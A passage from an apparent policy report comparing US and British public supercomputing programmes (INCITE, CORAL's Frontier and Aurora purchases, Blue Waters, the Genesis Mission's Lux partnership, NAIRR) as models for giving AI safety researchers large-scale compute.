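Panels of outside scientists, 109 of them for 2026, rank the proposals by their likely scientific impact. Staff at the two computing centres then check whether each team's software is ready for the machine. Both steps favour experienced supercomputer users. To help newcomers, INCITE sets aside 10% of its time for researchers within ten years of their doctorate who have not led an INCITE project. For 2026, they received 16%. The centres also give out small amounts of time throughout the year, which applicants can use to prepare their software and measure how fast it runs.

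A safety researcher's proposal would compete with projects on subjects such as galaxies, fusion reactors and HIV. Reviewers would have to decide, for example, whether learning why a model deceives its users matters more than learning how a virus's outer protein moves. ASCI's reviewers had a simpler job because they could ask which centre would be most useful to the weapons programme.

| | ASCI's five centres | INCITE |
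|---|---|---|
| Who chose the topics | Universities, to fit ASCI's needs | Applicants |
| Who made the final choice | Defense Programs and the three laboratories | Managers of the two computing centres, with the department's approval |
| Time from call to start | Under a year | About ten months |
| Length of award | Five years, then renewed | One to three years, with a yearly review |
| Money for staff | Included in $4–5 million a year | None |
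| Technical help | Experts from all three laboratories | One adviser for every four or five projects |
| Publication | Open | Open, unless the user pays |

Applicants choose their research topics more freely in INCITE, but the department keeps some control over how the machines are used. INCITE gets up to 60% of the machines' time. Another 30% goes to a competition for work that fits the department's mission, and the directors of the computing centres give out the remaining 10%.

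Neither programme awarded computer time quickly. INCITE's call for 2027 ran from 8 April to 15 June 2026, for awards starting on 1 February 2027. If a company released a worrying new AI model in July 2026, a researcher who wanted a large award to study it would have missed the deadline. On the same timetable, the next awards would start in February 2028, about 19 months after the release. Researchers can ask the centre directors for time at any time of year, as the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering* (2026) explains. But these awards are limited to thousands of node-hours, roughly 1% of a typical INCITE award. A safety programme would need a larger reserve for urgent work.

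### Independence from the host

ASCI's centres could publish their results, but they had no access to the weapons programs. If a centre showed that a method failed on a rocket, the laboratories could reply that a weapon was different. Similarly, when an AI safety researcher finds a fault in a freely available model, the developer of a closed model can reply that its own does not share the fault. ASCI also funded the centres and decided after five years whether to continue. A five-year contract gives a university some protection against a displeased sponsor, but Larzelere describes no dispute that tested this.

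INCITE expects researchers to publish in open, peer-reviewed journals. Berrill and colleagues list project leaders' duties, which include quarterly reports, an annual survey and thanking the programme in their papers. The list does not include getting the department's approval before publishing. INCITE users therefore seem to have more freedom than ASCI's centres, since they choose their own subjects and get their research money elsewhere.

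This freedom has probably seldom been seriously tested, because the department has little reason to mind what a scientist discovers about a distant galaxy. It might mind more about a finding that embarrassed one of its own AI projects or a company that supplied its computers, and the researcher would then have little formal protection. The managers of the computing centres make the final selection of projects, and every project needs the department's approval. Projects that last several years must apply for renewal annually. The managers can also reassign a project's unused time after discussing it with the project's leader.

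Outside reviewers are the main safeguard, since managers start from the reviewers' rankings. But INCITE sends applicants only the reviewers' written reports, not their rankings, and applicants can appeal only over a suspected error in the process, such as a clerical mistake. A researcher whose proposal was rejected despite ranking near the top would have no sure way of knowing how it had ranked. A safety programme could easily reduce this risk by giving applicants their rankings and requiring managers to explain in writing any departure from the panel's order.

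## CORAL: buying for weapons work and open science together

Oak Ridge and Argonne acquired Frontier and Aurora, the main machines offered in the INCITE competition, through joint purchases with Livermore. The three laboratories called their partnership CORAL, the Collaboration of Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore. Livermore needed computers for secret weapons work, while the other two needed them for outside scientists who publish their results.

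The partnership between the Department of Energy's weapons and science offices grew out of a problem they shared. In 2008 Roadrunner, a Los Alamos machine, became the first to reach one petaFLOP/s, or 1,000 teraFLOP/s. The next goal was one exaFLOP/s, a thousand times faster. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Journey to Frontier* reports that the lab's Jaguar machine did 328 million operations a second per watt in 2009. At that efficiency an exaFLOP/s machine would have needed about three gigawatts, as much as three large nuclear reactors produce. Engineers also feared that such a machine would crash every few minutes. In 2011 the two offices agreed to work on exascale computing together.

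### One request, three purchases

Coghlan and Bland, who directed the projects at Argonne and Oak Ridge, explained the first CORAL purchase to the department's scientific advisers in *Acquisition of the next generation Leadership Systems* (2014). The three laboratories first agreed on one set of technical requirements, and Livermore issued a single request for proposals for all three. The laboratories would then choose two suppliers with different designs. They would jointly manage a development contract with each supplier, but each laboratory would sign its own contract to buy a machine. Oak Ridge and Argonne had to choose different designs, while Livermore could choose either.

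The suppliers were bidding in 2014 on machines for 2017, so the purchase contracts began with targets that both sides thought the development work could achieve. Once the results came in, each laboratory would make a "go/no-go" decision, either going ahead with the targets as binding requirements or declining the machine before the supplier built it. Los Alamos had lacked this choice when SGI cancelled Blue Mountain's processor. Coghlan and Bland based the arrangement on Livermore and Argonne's earlier joint purchase of two IBM machines, Sequoia and Mira.

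The request had few mandatory requirements because the laboratories wanted to consider as many designs as possible. It asked for a peak of at least 100 petaFLOP/s, a power supply of no more than 20 megawatts, and an average of at least six days between failures that needed a person to step in. The most important criterion was speed on the kinds of program the laboratories ran. The goal was four to eight times the speed of existing computers for programs that fill the whole machine, and six to twelve times for large batches of smaller jobs. The laboratories therefore set numerical goals for both capability and capacity, which ASCI's 100-teraFLOP/s target had not done.

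Livermore could not give bidders secret programs to test, so it used short, unclassified ones that put the same demands on a computer. One of these, LULESH, simulates a simple explosion. The test set also included programs that model climate and the evolution of the universe. Eight teams of about ten experts each, including some from Los Alamos or Sandia, reviewed the bids for three weeks and then met for two days. A smaller group of managers made the choice.

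Buying together reduced the number of requests companies had to answer and let the laboratories pool their development money. It also gave each laboratory a second design to switch to if its own failed. AI safety researchers could get the same benefits if their sponsor joined another agency's purchase, provided the test set included a training run of the kind they need.

### Paying for the missing technology

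The Department of Energy also paid for research not tied to any particular machine, as ASCI had done with its PathForward contracts in the 1990s. FastForward paid companies to improve processors and memory, and DesignForward paid for work on networks and on fitting the parts together. The department credits the two programmes, which ran from 2011 to 2015, with many of the technologies in its exascale machines.

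The first FastForward awards, in 2012, came to about $62 million, and the first DesignForward awards, a year later, to about $25 million. A second round of FastForward in 2014 provided $100 million to AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel and Nvidia. In 2017 the department revived the old name, PathForward, for a larger programme and promised $258 million over three years to the same five companies and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). The companies had to pay at least 40% of the total cost, which brought the total to at least $430 million.

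A company that pays 40% of the cost is likely to choose work that will also help it sell products. ASCI had wanted this from the Blue machines, and it limits the risk of paying for something that only the government will buy. But it also gives the company a say in what gets researched. AI chip makers already spend heavily on faster chips, so a safety programme would get more from paying for features that few other customers request, such as better ways to record what happens inside a model while it runs.

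It is hard to tell how much the contracts achieved. AMD received money in every round and later supplied the processors for Frontier and El Capitan. Intel also received money, but its processors delayed Aurora by years. IBM and Nvidia, which had supplied the previous generation, won none of the three exascale machines. Spreading the money did leave the laboratories with a choice of suppliers. Oak Ridge drafted requirements for another programme of this type in *New Frontiers Draft Technical Requirements* (October 2023).

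### Five machines

CORAL bought Summit, Sierra and Aurora through its first request for proposals, and Frontier and El Capitan through a second request in April 2018. The delays below are approximate because they are calculated from the date in the first published plan to the date of the nearest equivalent event.

| Machine | Laboratory and use | Price ($ million) | Request | First plan | Outcome | Delay |
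|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | Oak Ridge, open science | 205 | Early 2014 | Delivery in 2017, acceptance in 2018 | In place by mid-2018 | Some months |
| Sierra | Livermore, weapons | About 120 | Early 2014 | Delivery in 2017, acceptance in 2018 | In place by mid-2018 | Some months |
| Aurora | Argonne, open science | 200, later 500 | Early 2014 | Installation in 2018 | Installed in June 2023 | About five years |
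| Frontier | Oak Ridge, open science | 600 | April 2018 | Delivery by July 2021 | Last cabinet in October 2021 | Three months |
| El Capitan | Livermore, weapons | 600 | April 2018 | Acceptance by the end of 2023 | Entered the rankings in November 2024 | About a year |

R&D World's *Department of Energy Awards $425 Million in Next-gen Supercomputing Technologies* (2014) reported $325 million for Summit and Sierra together. Summit's price comes from The Next Platform's *Bidders Off And Running After $1.8 Billion DOE Exascale Super Deals*, and Sierra's is the $325 million total minus Summit's price.

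Summit and Sierra were similar machines from IBM, with Nvidia GPUs doing most of the calculation. Livermore put four GPUs in each node and Oak Ridge put six. Neither choice suited every program. *The Design, Deployment, and Evaluation of the CORAL Pre-Exascale Systems* found that programs small enough to fit in the GPUs' own fast memory gained the most and might benefit from more GPUs. It also found that other programs depended more on the connection between the GPUs and the CPUs. In June 2018, Summit ranked first in the world and Sierra ranked third.

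The GPUs supplied more than 90% of Sierra's computing power, so Livermore had to rewrite large parts of its weapons software to use them. IBM and Nvidia staff worked on this with the weapons laboratories for years. On Sierra, a detailed simulation of fluids mixing took two or three days instead of more than a month, and scientists could run it routinely.

The second request was for two or three machines at $400 million to $600 million each, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Rick Perry Announces $1.8 Billion Initiative for New Supercomputers* (2018). Nextgov's *DOE commits to more exascale* (2018) noted that no money was available yet for any of them. The department promised 50 to 100 times the performance of the fastest American computer at the time, Oak Ridge's Titan. Frontier's peak speed is about 76 times Titan's. The Next Platform took the target to be 50 times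 Summit's speed, but the same article gives the required peak as 1.3 exaFLOP/s, which is only about six times Summit's.

The machines were getting more expensive even as computing got cheaper. Titan had cost $99 million, Summit cost more than twice that, and Frontier cost six times as much as Titan. But the price of a teraFLOP/s of peak speed fell from about $3,700 on Titan to $1,000 on Summit and $300 on Frontier.

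### Frontier: from request to production

Oak Ridge ordered Frontier from Cray in November 2018 and announced the choice in May 2019. HPE bought Cray later that year. The request for proposals had set limits for electricity and cooling, so the laboratory could start on the building before it knew who would supply the machine. The room had 15 megawatts of power and might need 40. In *So… You want to install an exscale supercomputer?*, Rogers describes two new power lines that crossed more than two miles of forest, where crews had to work around bats' mating and nursing seasons.

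The pandemic then disrupted the supply of parts. In May 2021, two months before Frontier was due, HPE showed Oak Ridge's Scott Atchley a list of 150 essential parts that it could not find. Most were cheap, such as voltage regulators and oscillators. The processors were not among the main problems, because the government had used the Defense Production Act to get priority for them. Ten HPE employees searched for the missing parts full-time, and the last of the 74 cabinets arrived on 18 October.

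Getting Frontier's 60 million parts to work together took longer than delivering them. A week before the May 2022 deadline for the TOP500 ranking, the machine was running at little more than half the promised speed. Its power use rose and fell every four minutes, which engineers saw only when all the nodes ran together. Like the users of ASCI Q, they could not find the fault by testing parts separately. On 27 May, after the original deadline, Frontier completed a Linpack run at 1.1 exaFLOP/s, and it entered the rankings in first place in June.

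Acceptance testing began with the Linpack run. Oak Ridge then checked that programs gave correct answers, ran fast enough and kept running under a realistic mix of jobs. Stability was usually the hardest to achieve, according to insideHPC's *OLCF’s Doug Kothe on Pushing Frontier Across the Exascale Line* (2022). Frontier entered full production in March 2023, almost five years after the request. ASCI Red had taken about 29 months from the first meeting to service, but it had far fewer parts and used an existing type of processor.

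### Aurora: three designs in ten years

Aurora was the other half of the first CORAL purchase and had to differ from Summit. Intel was the main contractor, and Cray would build the machine. The Next Platform reported a $200 million contract, with installation planned for 2018. The design relied on Knights Hill, a future Intel processor with many small cores on one chip.

Intel dropped Knights Hill in 2017, and Argonne changed the contract instead of cancelling it. The new Aurora was due in 2021 as the first American exascale computer. Intel then redesigned it around GPUs, with six GPUs and two ordinary processors in each node, though it had much less experience with GPUs than Nvidia or AMD. The Next Platform's *First Look At Oak Ridge’s “Frontier” Exascaler, Contrasted To Argonne’s “Aurora”* reported that Intel had trouble manufacturing the processors and that the delivery slipped again.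 Frontier, which Oak Ridge had ordered later, overtook Aurora.

Intel and HPE finished installing Aurora in June 2023. It passed one exaFLOP/s on Linpack in May 2024, two years after Frontier, and Argonne opened it to researchers in January 2025. By then the contract was worth about $500 million. In October 2021 Intel had told investors to expect a $300 million charge in its federal business, which trade reporters linked to Aurora. If they were right, the loss equaled about three-fifths of the contract price.

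Argonne eventually got a much better machine. Aurora's peak is nearly two exaFLOP/s, about eleven times the 180 petaFLOP/s in the original design. Public money was also fairly well protected, because Intel bore much of the cost of its own delays, but the contract could not make the processors arrive on time. CORAL's rules allowed Argonne to switch to the IBM design that was working at Oak Ridge, but this would have left the department with one design instead of two. The department's wish to keep two designs probably discouraged it from using the fallback that having two was supposed to provide.

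Having two designs worked well for the country as a whole. Summit and Sierra arrived close to schedule while Aurora was in trouble, and scientists who would have used Aurora could apply for time at Oak Ridge. The exascale machines are less varied than the first request was meant to produce, because Cray, now part of HPE, helped build all three. The Next Platform reported in 2019 that Cray was the main contractor on two of them. Frontier and El Capitan also both use AMD processors, so a serious fault in AMD's design could have affected open science and weapons work at once.

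El Capitan's delay was shorter. Livermore first tested the technology on small early systems, as ASCI had done. *Level-2 Milestone 7907* (Bertsch, 2022) reports on the deployment of one in June 2022. The full machine entered the rankings in first place in November 2024.

### The November 2026 rankings

El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora are now the world's second-, third- and fourth-fastest computers on Linpack, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). LineShine, in Shenzhen, overtook them in June 2026, and TOP500 (2026) found no change among the top ten in November. The figures below are from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), published in June, with speeds in exaFLOP/s.

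| Machine | Rank | Linpack | Peak | Linpack as a share of peak | Mixed-precision test | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 1 | 2.20 | 2.74 | 80% | 7.9 | 42.2 |
| El Capitan | 2 | 1.81 | 2.82 | 64% | 16.7 | 29.7 |
| Frontier | 3 | 1.35 | 2.06 | 66% | 11.4 | 24.6 |
| Aurora | 4 | 1.01 | 1.98 | 51% | 11.6 | 38.7 |

The mixed-precision test is a better guide for AI than Linpack. Linpack requires calculations with 64-bit numbers, which take more memory and time than shorter ones. The mixed-precision test lets a machine do much of the work with shorter numbers, as AI training does. LineShine ranks first on Linpack but fourth on this test. Aurora uses 57% more power than Frontier to do a quarter less work on Linpack, but scores slightly higher than Frontier on the mixed-precision test. A public AI programme that chose a computer by its TOP500 rank, which is based on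 Linpack, could easily buy the wrong one.

Scientific programs that constantly move data still run at a very small fraction of a machine's advertised peak speed. On a test that imitates them, El Capitan reached 17.4 petaFLOP/s, or about 0.6% of its peak. This is close to the bottom of the range that JASON found for weapons programs on ASCI's machines in 2003.

### Blue Waters: when the supplier left

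The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, bought a large machine without the weapons programme or any other partner. In 2007 it awarded the University of Illinois $208 million for Blue Waters, which IBM was to build and which was due in 2011. The machine was meant to sustain one petaFLOP/s on real scientific programs, which is harder than reaching that speed on the Linpack benchmark.

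IBM ended the contract that August, saying that the machine had become more complicated and would need much more money and technical support from IBM than it had expected. IBM returned the money and the university returned the equipment. Cray took over in November under a $188 million contract, using a design that was nearly ready to sell, and Blue Waters entered full service in March 2013. The university never entered Blue Waters in the TOP500 because it considered the list's benchmark, Linpack, a poor measure of scientific work.

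The purchase failed, but the project recovered after a delay of roughly two years. The refund protected the foundation's money, much as Intel protected Argonne's by taking the losses on Aurora. But IBM could abandon a contract with one university more easily than one with Livermore, which had bought a series of its machines and was likely to buy more. Intel's decision to stay with Aurora fits this explanation, since it was trying to enter the GPU market and the department was among the few customers for machines of that size. A safety programme that planned to buy only one computer would be in the University of Illinois's position, and should have a second supplier in mind before it signs.

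### What open science changed

The open machines had many more kinds of users than ASCI's machines did, and the department prepared for them early. Its Exascale Computing Project, which the science and weapons offices ran together, got 24 scientific applications ready for exascale machines. Thousands of people from laboratories, universities and companies took part. The weapons laboratories had to adapt programs that had outlived the original ASCI computers by more than ten years. The department compared this to changing a car's transmission while driving it full of passengers, because the laboratories still needed the programs to assess the stockpile.

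Much of the supporting software could serve both groups. Livermore and Sandia each wrote a library that lets the same program run on chips from different makers, and the weapons laboratories released many of their unclassified tools for anyone to use and improve. Earlier, ASCI had to write much of its software alone. AI safety researchers would have an even better start, because the main tools for training and running models are already free.

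INCITE gives free computing time only to researchers who intend to publish their results. The weapons laboratories also publish some of the work they do on Sierra, including research on the human heartbeat, but the results that justify buying the machine stay secret. An open programme has to justify itself with results that anyone can read and criticise.

Political support for CORAL was broader than for ASCI but less specific. President Barack Obama's 2015 order for a national computing strategy gave economic competitiveness and scientific discovery as its aims. Three years later, the department's announcement of the second CORAL request mentioned new materials, cancer, cheaper industrial products and nuclear security. None of these goals imposed a deadline, as the weapons designers' retirement had for ASCI. Frontier's team worked 16-hour shifts to meet the publication date of a ranking,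 which Oak Ridge calls "an artificial deadline".

Open science had no firm deadline, so it could tolerate a long delay. Aurora's users lost years they could have spent working on the machine, but no official was waiting for their answers. The weapons programme also tolerated delay fairly well, because it could keep using Sierra while El Capitan was late. Both groups study things that change slowly compared with AI. If the computing used to train notable models keeps doubling about every five months, it will grow more than 3,000-fold in the time Frontier took to go from request to full production.

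## The Genesis Mission: government AI machines shared with companies

In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced a new kind of partnership, in which companies would help pay for computers at the national laboratories and use some of the computing power themselves. The department said this would cut the time it takes to install a supercomputer "from years to months". *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) introduced the first of these computers, Lux, at Oak Ridge. A day later the department announced two much larger ones for Argonne. All three are now part of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025.

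### The executive order

The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the effort with the Manhattan Project. The energy secretary must connect the department's supercomputers, commercial cloud computing, federal scientific data and automated laboratories into one system, the American Science and Security Platform. Scientists would use it to train AI models on government data and run AI agents that test hypotheses. The goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

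The order gave the secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify the computers available, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one challenge. The last deadline fell on 21 August 2026, when Lux was not yet running, so any demonstration had to use other computers. These deadlines were counted from the day Trump signed the order, whereas ASCI's deadline followed from the weapons designers' retirement. Trump justified the urgency by citing a race for "global technology dominance" in AI.

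The order itself provided no money. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, said that federal commitments to expand the mission exceeded $5 billion (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). That is about what ASCI spent in its first decade, before adjusting for inflation. The department also named the first 278 projects it would fund. Darío Gil, the official in charge, has disputed reports that his office is taking the money from other research.

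### What is running in December 2026

Only one of the machines in the table is in service. A dash marks something that the announcements leave out.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main suppliers | GPUs | Promised for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE | More than 4,000 | Early 2026 | Running since November 2026 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | HPE, AMD | — | 2028 | On order |
| Equinox | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 10,000 | First half of 2026 | Planned |
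| Solstice | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 100,000 | — | Planned |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | HPE, Nvidia | — | — | Planned |

Lux was still under construction in July, according to StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*. It entered the TOP500 ranking in 14th place on 16 November. Four days later, almost 13 months after the announcement, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that it was live. Lux reached 0.22 exaFLOP/s on Linpack, about a sixth of Frontier's speed. It is better suited to AI, and the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility gives its peak as 20 exaFLOP/s for training with 8-bit numbers, about 63 times its peak with the 64-bit numbers that Linpack requires.

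The Argonne machines are further behind. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) said that construction of Equinox would begin immediately, and ITPro's *US Department of Energy's supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* said it would be delivered in the first half of 2026. But in mid-2026 Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as "in the planning stages", and neither the laboratory nor the department appears to have announced an opening since. Lux has about 3.5% of the GPUs that the department announced for the three partnership machines.

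The department also promised that Oracle would supply AI computing right away, while Argonne National Laboratory waited for Equinox. Argonne lists Aurora, Polaris and a service for running AI models as its current systems for the Genesis Mission, all of which use its own computers. Separately, it is installing three other AI systems under an older agreement with Nvidia, HPE and the technology company World Wide Technology, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*.

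The Department of Energy picked suppliers for the Mission and Vision supercomputers in October 2025, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers* (2025). In July 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, was still describing plans for the two machines (NNSA, 2026).

### Who pays for Lux and who uses it

Accounts of who paid for Lux's chips differ. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal*, citing Reuters, reported that the companies would pay for the hardware and software. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility describes AMD as "co-investing" with the department, which implies that the government paid for some of it. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, understands that AMD buys time on the machine at a price that covers Oak Ridge's costs. AMD (2025) said Lux and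 Discovery together involved $1 billion of private and public money, but did not say how it was split between the two machines or between the government and the companies. Discovery is an ordinary purchase and will be much larger than Lux, so it could account for most of that sum.

Oak Ridge provides the building and operates Lux for the department. Tom's Hardware presumes that the laboratory also supplies the electricity. None of these accounts identifies the legal owner of the equipment or who keeps it when the partnership ends.

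The division of machine time is much clearer. Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, with eight GPUs per node. Half of the time goes to the Genesis Mission. The other half is for customers who pay the department's standard rate and may keep their results private. AMD uses some of this half to develop and test its products, and offers some to partners, which can be companies or public bodies. Partners may use their hours on small jobs or on nearly the whole machine at once, so Genesis researchers are not guaranteed half of the GPUs at any given time. Someone planning a large training run would need to know whose job goes first.

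The department said it chose Discovery's suppliers through a competitive, "traditional" procurement, but it announced no competition for Lux. The list of Lux's partners also changed. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) reported that Lux would use Oracle's cloud system, but according to Lockwood, all references to Oracle disappeared around early 2026. In a competition, a change like that might have given losing bidders grounds to complain, but Lux had no known losing bidders.

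Even less is public about the Argonne machines. Nvidia says the Solstice arrangement includes "industry investments and use cases", so companies will presumably pay for it and use it. Lockwood found it unclear who was paying for Solstice, where it would be located or what research it was for. Argonne has since confirmed that the machine will be on the laboratory's campus. The table compares the partnerships with Frontier, which the department bought through a joint competition with other laboratories.

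| | Frontier | Lux | Equinox and Solstice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the hardware | The department | The department and AMD, in undisclosed shares | The department and companies, in undisclosed shares |
| Site | Oak Ridge | Oak Ridge | Argonne |
| Public programmes' share of the time | Nearly all | Half | Undisclosed |
| Did suppliers compete? | Yes | No competition announced | No competition announced |

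### Speed and private money

The best argument for sharing is speed. ASCI Red took 21 months from the announcement of its contract to full service and Frontier took nearly four years, while Lux took less than 13 months. At its recent pace, the computing used to train notable models grows about sixfold even in that time.

But Lux's size and choice of chip probably explain more of the difference than the partnership does. Lux has about a tenth as many GPUs as Frontier and uses a chip that AMD was already selling, while Frontier's and Discovery's designs relied on chips still in development. An ordinary purchase of 4,000 existing GPUs would also have been much quicker than Frontier. Lux still opened at least seven months late, if "early 2026" meant the first quarter. Equinox has the same type of partnership and also uses an existing chip, but it was still being planned when it was due to arrive.

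Private money is the other attraction, although its value to the public depends on terms that the department has not disclosed. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a machine costs $200 million to buy and $100 million to run over its life, and that the government and its partners each get half of the time:

- If the companies buy the hardware and the government pays to run it, the government's half costs $100 million.
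- If the partners pay half of all the costs, the government's half costs $150 million.
- If the partners pay only half of the running costs, the government's half costs $250 million.

Buying the machine outright would cost $300 million, or $150 million for each half. The government gets a bargain in the first case, breaks even in the second and subsidises its partners in the third. The report in Tom's Hardware resembles the first case. Lockwood's account fits the second or the third, depending on whether AMD's price includes a share of the hardware. The department normally charges the full cost for private work on its open-science machines, so the second case is more likely than the third. In the second case, the partnership lets the department run a machine twice as large as it could otherwise afford, but its own half is no cheaper.

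A company that uses the machine also has a reason to keep it working well. IBM withdrew from Blue Waters, which it was building for someone else. AMD does its own development work on Lux, so faults in the machine would disrupt AMD's work as well as the scientists'.

### Dependence and the public's return

Sharing also gives the supplier a continuing role in the research. AMD has invited scientists with funded projects to bring it their models and data problems, so that it can identify work that is ready for Lux and "build repeatable success stories". This technical help is useful, and ASCI's suppliers gave similar help. But AMD also sells chips to AI developers, and it would gain little from a study that exposed a dangerous fault in a customer's model. Oak Ridge runs Lux and handles applications, which offers some protection. Nothing published so far shows whether AMD can influence which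 Genesis projects get computing time.

Without a competition, the department also has no rival offers to compare. Another supplier might have accepted a quarter of the time instead of half, or paid more for it. ASCI's first purchases were hurried, but companies still bid against one another for Red and the two Blues.

The executive order requires the department to structure its partnerships so that they "maximize public benefit", but does not define the phrase or set a minimum public share. It also requires a yearly report to the president on what the partnerships cover and achieve, but does not require anyone to publish it. The first report was due by 24 November 2026. An auditor of Lux would find "public benefit" as hard to judge as GAO found ASCI's undefined milestones, and would also need to see the contract.

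### Who may use the machines

The Genesis half of Lux is 14 million GPU-hours a year, or about 1,600 GPUs running continuously. This is generous for a few large projects but not for many. An equal split among the first 278 projects would give each about six GPUs all year. Many may not need Lux, so those that do will probably get more. Funded teams also get technical help. Argonne National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission* (2026) describes an October 2026 event they could attend, where experts helped them connect their work to the platform. Microsoft has offered researchers $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits over three years.

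The executive order does not list AI safety among its purposes. The department's challenges had to cover advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors. The White House later added others. Burt mentions finding the causes of chronic disease, improving the power grid, detecting biological threats early, and designing weapons faster. Early detection of biological threats would help against one danger that worries AI safety researchers, the use of AI to make a biological weapon, but it is not research on AI models themselves.

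The energy secretary must review the list of challenges every year, and other agencies may propose new ones. A safety programme could enter the Genesis Mission this way if an agency sponsored it. Its researchers would still have to pass the mission's vetting, which the order requires to meet "the highest standards". Vetting could be slow or impossible for researchers from other countries.

They could also buy time from the paid half, which has no list of approved subjects. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours in six months, or 1.4 million GPU-hours, enough to keep 320 GPUs busy for the whole period. Oak Ridge does not state the price alongside these terms, but even at $1 per GPU-hour the smallest purchase would cost $1.4 million. A government institute might afford that, but few academic researchers could.

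Companies are already planning to use the paid half. Arena Physica announced in November 2026 that it would train its next model on Lux with AMD, according to EconoTimes' *Arena Physica Plans Heaviside Training on AMD-Powered Lux* (2026). The model predicts electromagnetic fields, which helps engineers design chips and communications equipment. The company has not disclosed how much computing time it will get.

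### OpenAI's models on Venado

Lux gives researchers computing power but no access to the leading closed models. A separate agreement shows that a developer will put such a model on a government computer under some conditions. In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, would run on its Nvidia supercomputer, Venado. OpenAI would install o1 or a related model with Microsoft's help, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*.

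Los Alamos National Laboratory first moved Venado to a classified network. By 28 August 2025, seven months after the announcement, Venado was running o3, which the laboratory described as OpenAI's latest reasoning model (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share the machine, and after a year the laboratory reported that they were using the models more. A Vox reporter who visited found little sign there of the fears of catastrophe common in discussions of AI elsewhere.

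To run its model on Venado's chips, OpenAI had to put a copy of the weights on the machine, outside its own data centres and those of its cloud suppliers. Developers of closed models refuse to do this for outside researchers. Venado is on a secret network whose users all work for three government laboratories. It is unclear from the public announcements whether the laboratories' staff can read or copy the weights, or whether OpenAI can remove them.

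The laboratories installed the models to help with national security research, which is different from studying the models themselves. Interpretability researchers would need permission and software to record the numbers inside o3 as it ran, and retraining it would require changing its weights. Venado's hardware might be capable of both. Los Alamos had worked with OpenAI on AI safety before the installation, so it has some of the right expertise. Its scientists do not work for OpenAI, but they rely on the company for the model, and secrecy rules could prevent them from publishing a worrying result.

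Moving the arrangement to an open machine would remove much of the protection that OpenAI had on Venado. Lux has the same security controls as Frontier, which allow export-restricted data but not classified work. Oak Ridge plans stronger controls for medical records and some military technology. Even with those, a developer would be putting its model weights on a computer shared with AMD and other companies, some of which could be its competitors.

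## Public computing for AI researchers in the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain also run programmes that give computing time to AI researchers outside the large companies. The American programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), began by pooling federal agencies' existing computers with computing donated by companies. Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) used public money to buy new machines, as ASCI had.

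### The American pool

Congress ordered a plan for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. In January 2023 a task force of officials, academics and company researchers proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The task force recommended a mix of computers, including at least one that could train a model with a trillion parameters. A pilot began a year later without such a budget. The National Science Foundation (NSF) led it with ten other federal agencies, and 25 companies and non-profit organisations contributed.

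Oak Ridge offered time on Summit, which it had bought through CORAL, and several universities offered time on supercomputers that NSF had paid for. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for using its models in research on their safety and social effects. Altogether the pilot started with about 3.8 exaFLOP/s of AI computing, roughly what 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide.

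The first call for proposals was for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It covered much of what independent safety researchers do, such as testing models, making them easier to interpret and defending them against attack. NSF announced the first 35 projects in May 2024. Later calls were open to AI research in many other fields and to teaching. By the summer of 2025, the pilot had supported more than 400 research teams.

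If 400 teams had shared the original capacity equally and simultaneously, each would have had the equivalent of about 12 H100s. Real awards differed in size and ran at different times, so this is only a rough guide. That share is about three times what a typical academic AI researcher has, but leading developers train on tens of thousands of chips or more.

### Many small awards or a few large ones

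Small awards suit a programme meant to widen access. They reach students and less wealthy universities, and they spread the risk when nobody knows which idea will work. They are also enough for much safety research, including most short tests of a finished model. But some questions about AI models can only be answered by training one, and many small awards cannot be combined into one large training run.

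The British government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) criticised Britain's earlier methods of sharing public computers for "favouring high throughput rather than high impact", and adopted the principle of "big bets over small wins". The AI Research Resource (AIRR) would be open to everyone, but the government would not spread its capacity thinly. In 1998 the US General Accounting Office (GAO) made a related complaint about small jobs on the American weapons laboratories' largest computers. But GAO also objected to idle processors, whereas the British government worried that managers who focus on keeping a machine full will prefer whatever fills it most easily.

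NAIRR's managers could not have combined its computers for one very large job, because the machines were at different sites, used different chips and belonged to different organisations.

### Relying on donors

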